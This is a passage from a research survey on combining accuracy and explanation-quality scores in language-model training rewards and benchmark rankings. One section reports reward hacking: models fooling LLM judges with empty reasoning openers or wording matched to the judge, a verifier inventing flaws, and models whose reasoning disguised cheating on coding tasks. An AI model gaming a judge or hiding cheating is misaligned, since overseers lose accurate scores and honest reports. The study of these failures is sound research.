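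In this example, the quality score compensates for failures of the answer check, which is the reverse of using a correctness gate to limit the effect of a weak quality score. Multiplying the scores can do both if at least one of the two checks catches the problem. Adding them with more weight on the discriminator would also give honesty the higher reward here, but the experiment tested only equal weights.

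Other comparisons are smaller and harder to interpret. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained a model on GSM8K and tested it on 100 problems. It reached 40% accuracy with a reward based on the answer and format, and 28% with a weighted sum that also covered fluency, the appearance of the reasoning and other measures. Two schedules that switched between these rewards reached 33%. Each reward had only one training run, so chance could explain much of the difference. The sum also gave partial credit for numbers close to the right answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding explanation quality.

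In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), by contrast, small models trained only on rewards for their reasoning steps improved from 33% to 64% accuracy. A summed reward that weighted the steps at 0.9 and the answer at 0.1 produced the largest share of valid reasoning, 60%, but the analysis of reasoning used only 45 questions. The two studies scored reasoning in very different ways, which probably matters more than the fact that both added the scores.

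### Paying a model to admit its mistakes

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses multiplication to train a verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended only on the format and on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if the flaws it listed were invented.

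To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The new reward is:

verifier's reward = format × accuracy of the score × quality of the analysis

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier both measured that quality and supplied part of the reward, so some of the increase could come from learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no better.

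The model that writes the proofs gets a mixture of a sum and a product. It writes a proof, then assesses it. If the format is right, the reward is:

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its analysis)

A perfect proof with a perfect self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless and explains the flaws well, but 0 if the model rates it as perfect.

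Unlike a plain product, this reward distinguishes between two kinds of wrong output. An output like C would earn something if it openly acknowledged its mistake, while an output like D would earn nothing for defending one. The model can also learn from problems it never solves, as long as some of its self-assessments are more accurate than others. This reward is less likely than an ordinary sum to favor polished wrong answers, because an admission of error earns credit only if the verifier also finds the proof wrong.

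### Learning to please the judge

Training gives a model many chances to find responses that a judge scores too highly. If a program reliably checks answers, a correctness gate confines this problem to right answers. If an LLM judge checks them instead, the model may be able to get wrong answers past the gate too. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies how models in training exploit such judges. The responses it tests include an opening such as "Thought process:" with no work or answer after it.

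Judges of reasoning have similar weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI system that repeatedly revised its own instructions to improve its scores. The share of its reasoning that passed the judge's test rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after a change that matched the judge's wording but added nothing of substance. This was not reinforcement learning, but the system was also optimizing for a higher score. Sahoo notes that a model can earn credit for apparent reasoning steps by inserting words such as "first" and "second" without any real logic.

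When the reward is a plain product of accuracy and explanation quality, a model that answers correctly can raise its reward as much by appealing to the judge's preferences as by explaining better. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists gating among the remedies for reward hacking, but a gate cannot distinguish between these two cases.

One defence is to keep updating the judge. In Damani and colleagues' arithmetic task, cheating briefly increased around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. They suggest that the discriminator, which they retrained throughout, had learned to recognise the cheating. Another precaution is to evaluate the finished model with a different judge, as Liu and colleagues did, so that tricks that work only on the training judge do not inflate the final results.

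Training pressure on a model's visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative about how the model reached its answer. Even rewards that ignore the reasoning can have this effect. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models learned to cheat on coding tasks. When their instructions prohibited this, their written reasoning often hid or disguised the cheating.

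## Other ways of combining accuracy and explanation quality

The alternatives to multiplying the two scores differ mainly in compensation, which is how far good explanations can make up for wrong answers and vice versa. Five invented systems show how this affects a ranking. The letters that label them are unrelated to the four Ghanzi outputs.

| System | Accuracy (S_T) | Explanation quality (S_E) |
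|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 |

### Averages and the minimum

The **weighted arithmetic mean** is w × S_T + (1 − w) × S_E, where w is the weight on accuracy. With equal weights, a point gained on one measure cancels a point lost on the other, however low the other has fallen. Developers therefore do best by working on whichever measure is easier to improve.

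The **geometric mean**, familiar from the HDI, ranks systems exactly as the product does.

The **harmonic mean**, 2 × S_T × S_E / (S_T + S_E), is the formula F1 uses to combine precision and recall. It penalises imbalance more than the product does, so it gives developers a stronger reason to work on the weaker measure.

The **minimum** is simply the lower of the two scores. It allows no compensation at all, and improving the stronger measure earns nothing.

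To see how much these rules differ, suppose a system has a quality of 0.50 and we want to know how accurate it must be to tie with System C:

- Under the arithmetic mean with equal weights, it needs an accuracy of 0.86.
- Under the product or the geometric mean, it needs about 0.925.
- Under the harmonic mean, it would need 1.06, which is impossible.
- Under the minimum, no accuracy is high enough.

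With a quality of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.90, System A beats C under the arithmetic mean but loses to it under the other rules.

Changing the weights of an arithmetic mean can't make C the winner, because a half-and-half mixture of A and B would score 0.70 on both measures, slightly more than C does. B wins if the weight on accuracy is below 0.5, A wins between 0.5 and 0.8, and D wins above that. An evaluator who wants a balanced system may therefore never find it by adjusting weights.

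A product can also have weights, as exponents: S_T^w × S_E^(1−w). C wins only if w is between about 0.48 and 0.52, so a small change from equal weights removes the lead it has on the plain product.

### Thresholds and priorities

**All-or-nothing credit** counts a question only if the answer is right and the explanation meets a fixed standard, as in FEVER. The result equals the product score if every explanation is rated pass or fail. If explanations have graded ratings, the all-or-nothing score can't be calculated from S_T and S_E alone.

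Suppose each explanation gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and only a 1 passes. System A's explanations average 0.50, which could happen if half got 1 and the rest got 0, or if none got 1. Its all-or-nothing score could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.45. System B's average of 0.90 is only possible if at least 70% of its explanations got 1, so its score is between 0.35 and 0.45. Developers can raise a system's score by improving explanations just enough to pass, but not by turning terrible explanations into mediocre ones.

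**Setting a minimum accuracy and then ranking by quality** excludes every system below the minimum and ignores accuracy among the rest. The winner depends on the minimum. B wins if the minimum is 0.50 or lower, C if it is above 0.50 and up to 0.68, A if it is above 0.68 and up to 0.90, and D if it is above 0.90 and up to 0.95. Evaluators should therefore fix the minimum before they see the results.

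**Lexicographic order** ranks systems by accuracy and uses explanation quality only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, so in practice the ranking usually depends on accuracy alone, and developers have little reason to improve explanations.

Treating small differences in accuracy as ties, and breaking those ties by explanation quality, can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three systems have accuracies of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.84 and qualities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and differences in accuracy of up to 0.04 count as ties. The second system beats the first on quality, and the third beats the second on quality, but the first beats the third on accuracy. Sorting accuracies into fixed bands avoids the circle, but it separates systems whose accuracies fall just either side of a boundary.

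### The five systems under every rule

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.462 | 0.285 | 0.360 | C, A = B, E, D |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.625 | 0.600 | A = B, C, D, E |
| Arithmetic mean, 70% on accuracy | 0.780 | 0.620 | 0.680 | 0.755 | 0.600 | A, D, C, B, E |
| Geometric mean | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.680 | 0.534 | 0.600 | C, A = B, E, D |
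| Harmonic mean | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.456 | 0.600 | C, A = B, E, D |
| Minimum | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.300 | 0.600 | C, E, A = B, D |
| All-or-nothing, if explanations only pass or fail | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.462 | 0.285 | 0.360 | C, A = B, E, D |
| Accuracy of at least 0.65, then quality | 0.50 | excluded | 0.68 | 0.30 | excluded | C, A, D |
| Lexicographic (accuracy shown) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.60 | D, A, C, E, B |
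| On the Pareto front? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | – |

C leads A on both the product and the harmonic mean here. If C scored 0.65 on both accuracy and explanation quality, A would lead on the product (0.450 against 0.423), but C would still lead on the harmonic mean (0.650 against 0.643).

D comes first under one rule and last under five. C is better than E on both measures, so no sensible rule would rank it below E, and none of these does. E is off the Pareto front for the same reason.

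Adding another system to the comparison can make the choice of rule irrelevant. Besides the two versions of OFA-X that nearly tied on VCR, Plüster and colleagues tested a larger model, which had an accuracy of 74.9 and an explanation score of 77.8. It scored higher than the other two on both measures, so every rule in the table that doesn't exclude it would rank it first. Its 0.5-point lead in explanation quality over the smaller version with better explanations could easily be chance, but its lead of almost 13 points in accuracy over that version is not.

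### Weighted totals and full credit

*GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both a weighted total and an all-or-nothing score for 12 models tested on 150 questions about the US manual of traffic signs and signals. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6, rated each answer's correctness, completeness, citations and faithfulness to the manual (not to the model's own process).

Answers earn up to 60 of the 100 points, with 22 for correctness, 12 for faithfulness, 10 for completeness, 6 for citations, 7 for correctness on questions about tables and figures, and 3 for relevance and concision. The other 40 points cover how well the system retrieved evidence and how reliable it was. Because the scores are added, better citations can partly offset wrong answers. "Full credit" is the share of answers with perfect marks on all four ratings. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 88.08 and got full credit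 on 80.0% of questions.

The two approaches can disagree even about which questions a model handles better:

| Claude Fable 5's answers | Correctness | Completeness | Faithfulness | Citations | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about text | 93.5% | 89.5% | 99.3% | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Questions about figures | 89.2% | 89.2% | 97.5% | 91.7% | 83.3% |

The model scored higher on text than on figures on all four averages, but it got full credit less often on text. This is probably because its text answers had many small faults, while its figure answers had fewer but larger ones. Any weighted total of these four averages would favour the text answers. That ranking would suit a reader who can tolerate a missing detail, but it might not suit an engineer who needs every exception in a rule.

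Full credit is also more sensitive to small faults. When Azad and colleagues removed a filter that selected figures for the model, the total fell by only 0.02 points. All six reduced versions of the system, presumably including the one without the filter, earned full credit on at most 114 questions, compared with 120 for the complete system. Azad and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of that difference may be chance.

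The olympiad benchmark by Chen and colleagues separates explanation quality from accuracy more clearly. In one prompt, a judge is instructed to rate a rationale from 1 to 5 without deducting points for a wrong final answer, if the reasoning is coherent and uses the information given. A useful attempt at a hard problem can therefore score well. The benchmark also has an all-or-nothing score, GPTScore, under which a solution passes only if its conclusion matches the reference and its reasoning is sound.

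GPTScore was lower than plain accuracy for weak models, which often picked the right option after flawed reasoning. It was higher for strong models, because the judge accepted correct answers that the automatic matching had rejected over their wording. Since GPTScore is both stricter about reasoning and more lenient about wording, comparing the two totals does not show how much each difference contributed.

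*ExplaGraphs* (2021) scores systems in three stages. A system reads a belief and an argument, decides whether the argument supports or opposes the belief, and draws a graph of the commonsense facts that link them. The first stage measures how often the decision is right. The second checks whether the graph has a valid structure. Only outputs that pass both reach the third stage, which checks whether the graph makes sense and implies the right decision.

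Suppose that 80 of 100 outputs have the right decision, 70 of those have a valid graph, and 25 of those graphs make sense. The final score of 25% is as strict as any all-or-nothing score, but a developer can also see from the stages that most of the loss comes from the content of the graphs.

### Putting both on one scale

An evaluator can also leave the combining to a judge. Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, had Gemini-3-pro give each output one mark from 0 to 5:

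| Mark | Answer | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | correct | sound |
| 4 | mostly correct | mostly correct |
| 3 | partially correct | partially correct |
| 2 | partially correct | unreasonable |
| 1 | mostly wrong | unreasonable |
| 0 | totally wrong, or no response | – |

The scale has no mark for a fully correct answer with an unreasonable justification, or for a mostly wrong answer with a reasonable one. The judge therefore has to decide how to weigh correctness against justification in exactly the cases where the choice of rule matters.

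A single mark also makes disagreements between the judge and human raters hard to interpret. Shih and colleagues conclude that the judge was slightly stricter than people. But in their published averages, it gave Gemini-2.5 higher marks than the three human raters did on all four kinds of input, by 0.10 to 0.54 marks. It rated the other two models lower than people did in six of eight cases. The judge may favour models from its own family, but readers cannot tell from the marks whether it was too generous about Gemini's answers or its justifications.

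### Rescaling before averaging

Adding scores is harder when they have different units. *UNIREX* (2021) trains a model for task performance, plausibility and faithfulness together, but their measures have no common scale. One remedy is to convert each score to a normalised gain, where the worst system in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then average the gains.

But a system's score then depends on its competitors. For the five systems above, the normalised gains average 0.61 for A, 0.52 for C, 0.50 for B and D, and 0.36 for E. Without D, the range of both measures shrinks, and the averages become 0.50 for A and B, 0.45 for C and 0.25 for E. B now scores higher than C, although neither system has changed. A fixed scale avoids this, but someone then has to justify where its zero is set, as with the product.

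### A priority order in training

Lexicographic order is more useful for single outputs than for whole systems. A single answer is usually either right or wrong, so ties in accuracy are common and explanation quality often decides the ranking.

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, use such an order in training. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Jang and colleagues first trained specialist teachers from the same starting model, which has about 30 billion parameters. In the simpler of two experiments, one teacher specialised in correct answers and good reasoning, and another in short solutions. The student then learned as follows:

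1. It writes several solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. For each solution, the method checks correctness first, then reasoning quality, then brevity. A solution fails on correctness if its answer is wrong, and on the other two if it scores below the average of the student's solutions to that problem.
3. The student learns from the teacher responsible for the first check that the solution failed. If it passed all three, nothing needs correcting.
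4. If a teacher's correction conflicts with that of a higher-priority teacher, the method removes the conflicting part.

A long solution with a wrong answer therefore gets a lesson in correctness, not in brevity.

Jang and colleagues report the "retained gain", which is the student's improvement over the starting model divided by the best specialist's improvement. The table shows results on three mathematics competitions. The other methods trained directly on the rewards instead of learning from specialists.

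| Method | Accuracy gain retained | Reasoning-quality gain retained | Brevity gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic distillation | 102.9% | 103.3% | 46.9% |
| Sum, equal weights | −457.9% | −154.4% | 355.8% |
| Sum, 25 times the weight on correctness | −31.5% | −2.4% | 90.5% |
| Sum, equal weights, with a correctness gate | 70.0% | 40.2% | 49.1% |

With equally weighted rewards and no correctness gate, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9% and the average solution shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, because the reward for brevity made up for wrong answers. Giving correctness 25 times the weight prevented most of the drop in accuracy but left it slightly below where it started. A gate that withheld the other rewards from wrong answers worked better than the extra weight, because short wrong answers then earned nothing.

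The advantage of the lexicographic method over the gate is less certain. The best specialist was only about 3.3 points more accurate than the starting model, so the difference between retaining 70% and 103% of that gain is about one point of accuracy, which could be due to chance. The two methods also differ in much more than the order of priorities.

In a more direct test of the order, the student learned from four specialists, either in order of priority or at random. Without the step that removes conflicts, the ordered version retained 54.0% of the accuracy gain, while random assignment left the student less accurate than at the start (−53.7%). With that step, the ordered version retained 90.6% of the gain.

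With four specialists, the full method retained 88.6% of the gain in reasoning correctness, but the priorities slightly worsened how well solutions checked their own work (−6.8%) and how efficient the reasoning was (−2.4%). Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can leave too little training signal for the lower priorities, since a solution reaches a later check only if it passes all the earlier ones. If explanations rank low and the model often answers wrongly, it may get little training on them.

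### Separate scores and Pareto fronts

The simplest alternative is to publish both scores. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) does this for 11 language models answering questions about life cycle assessment, which estimates the environmental impact of products. Seventeen practitioners wrote 168 reviews, giving accuracy and explanation separate scores from 1 to 4.

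Separate scores can help locate a problem. DeepSeek-r1 had the lowest explanation rating (2.13), although its accuracy rating was the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Donaldson and colleagues attribute the low explanation rating largely to their survey, which confused reviewers by displaying the model's reasoning trace and answer as one continuous text.

They also plotted the models in order of the average of the two ratings, with Llama 4 Scout first. A Pareto front needs no such average. Three models are on it:

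| Model | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.833 | 2.750 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.810 | 2.762 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.750 | 3.167 |

For each of the other eight models, at least one of these three is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. GPT-4.1 is on the Pareto front only because its explanation score is 0.012 higher than Gemini's, a difference far smaller than the standard error of either rating. A Pareto front does not take into account how large or certain a difference is.

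Schuff and colleagues propose turning Pareto fronts into a leaderboard. All systems on the front share first place. The organisers then remove those systems and find the front among the rest. The systems on this new front share second place, and so on. For the five invented systems, A, B, C and D would share first place and E would come second.

This method doesn't need weights. Stretching a scale or moving its zero doesn't change the result, whereas moving the zero can change the order under a product. The method also works for ratings that have an order but no meaningful distances, such as "weak yes" and "yes".

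The researchers describe three limits. Several systems can share first place. With many measures and few systems, nearly all the systems may end up on one front. And a developer can get a system onto the first front by making it excel on a single measure.

Their own results for 15 question-answering systems show all three. They used six human ratings and measurements, including usability, mental effort and time taken. Eight systems shared first place, six came second and one came third. Ties for first place become more common as measures are added. If 15 systems got random scores on unrelated measures, about 3 would share first place with two measures, and about 13 with six.

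One of the eight joint winners was an artificial system that gave random answers along with the reference facts. The reference answers and facts scored better than this system on usability, both explanation ratings and time. The artificial system must therefore have been a joint winner because of its score on mental effort or on how correct people thought its answers were. Mental effort is more likely, since its answers were random.

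Schuff and colleagues argue that joint winners are not a real problem, because no system on a front is worse than another on the same front. But this only means that none is worse on every measure. System D, whose explanations score 0.30, shares first place with C, though many users would consider D clearly worse. The researchers argue more convincingly that a really impressive system would beat all the current winners on every measure and form a new front by itself.

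Because S_E favours systems that answer only easy questions, it can also put a weak system on the front beside a strong one that explains just as well. One remedy is to calculate the front from accuracy and S_O. Of the invented systems, C, A and D would then stay on the front, but B would drop off because A is more accurate and has the same product.

### Four cells and a value for each

A table with four cells keeps more information than two averages. It shows how many right answers and how many wrong answers had good or poor explanations. "Good" has to be defined carefully for wrong answers. Below, an explanation is *convincing* if it makes the answer look correct, whether or not it is.

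An evaluator can score by use, assigning each combination of answer (right or wrong) and explanation (convincing or not) a value that reflects its worth to the intended user, then averaging over all outputs. Several familiar rules are special cases of this method. Accuracy gives 1 to every right answer, while the product gives 1 only to right answers with convincing explanations. Averaging accuracy with the quality of *all* explanations gives half credit to wrong answers with convincing explanations.

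The table applies these rules to two invented systems. It also includes values for a high-stakes use in which a convincing error does ten times as much harm as the best output does good.

| Output | System X | System Y | Value: accuracy | Value: product | Value: average of both | Value: high-stakes use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | 60% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, unconvincing | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
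| Wrong, convincing | 18% | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | 2% | 27% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Score of System X** | | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | −1.12 |
| **Score of System Y** | | | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.615 | 0.03 |

X scores higher than Y under the first three rules. It also has the higher S_E (0.75 against 0.71), so Y would not be on a Pareto front of accuracy and quality. But Y is much better for the high-stakes use, because its mistakes are easy to spot. With the other values unchanged, Y overtakes X once the penalty for a convincing error exceeds about 2.3. No rule that uses only S_T and S_E can reflect this advantage, because neither measure covers the explanations of wrong answers.

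The reason to set values by user is that different people need different things from an explanation. Schuff and colleagues argue that explanation quality exists only in relation to a particular group of users. For example, they say a heat map over a text may be enough for a developer but too hard for someone without a technical background to interpret. The values for a developer would differ too, since a wrong answer with an explanation that reveals the bug may be the most useful output.

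Whoever chooses the values could choose ones that favour their own system. Publishing the four percentages solves most of this problem, because readers can then apply their own values.

However, the percentages are harder to measure than S_E. Evaluators need ratings for wrong answers as well as right ones, and a cut-off between convincing and unconvincing explanations. The raters should know about as much as the intended users, because someone who already knows the correct answer will find few wrong ones convincing.

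### Choosing a rule for the purpose

**Ranking.** Organisers of a public leaderboard don't know how every reader will use the systems, so publishing both scores and a Pareto front is a good default, with margins of error so that tiny differences don't decide which systems are on the front. If they need a single order, the product suits tasks in which an answer and its explanation are nearly useless without each other. An arithmetic mean suits tasks in which each is useful alone, but it lets a system with a serious weakness do well. Calculating the order under two or three rules is also worthwhile. The orders may agree, as they did on the HotpotQA leaderboard, but if they differ, readers should see which systems changed position.

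An organisation choosing a system to deploy knows its users and can estimate how serious mistakes would be, so it should score systems for that use. A hospital and a trivia app developer could reasonably choose different systems from the same four percentages. If mistakes would be serious, the organisation should also set a minimum accuracy in advance, so that good explanations cannot compensate for an unacceptable error rate.

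Researchers who want to know why a system fails need more detail than a combined score gives. Separate ratings and the four cells (right or wrong answer, good or bad explanation) show whether the answers or the explanations are at fault, and staged scores show at which stage outputs start to fail. None of these methods measures faithfulness, which requires experiments that change the input.
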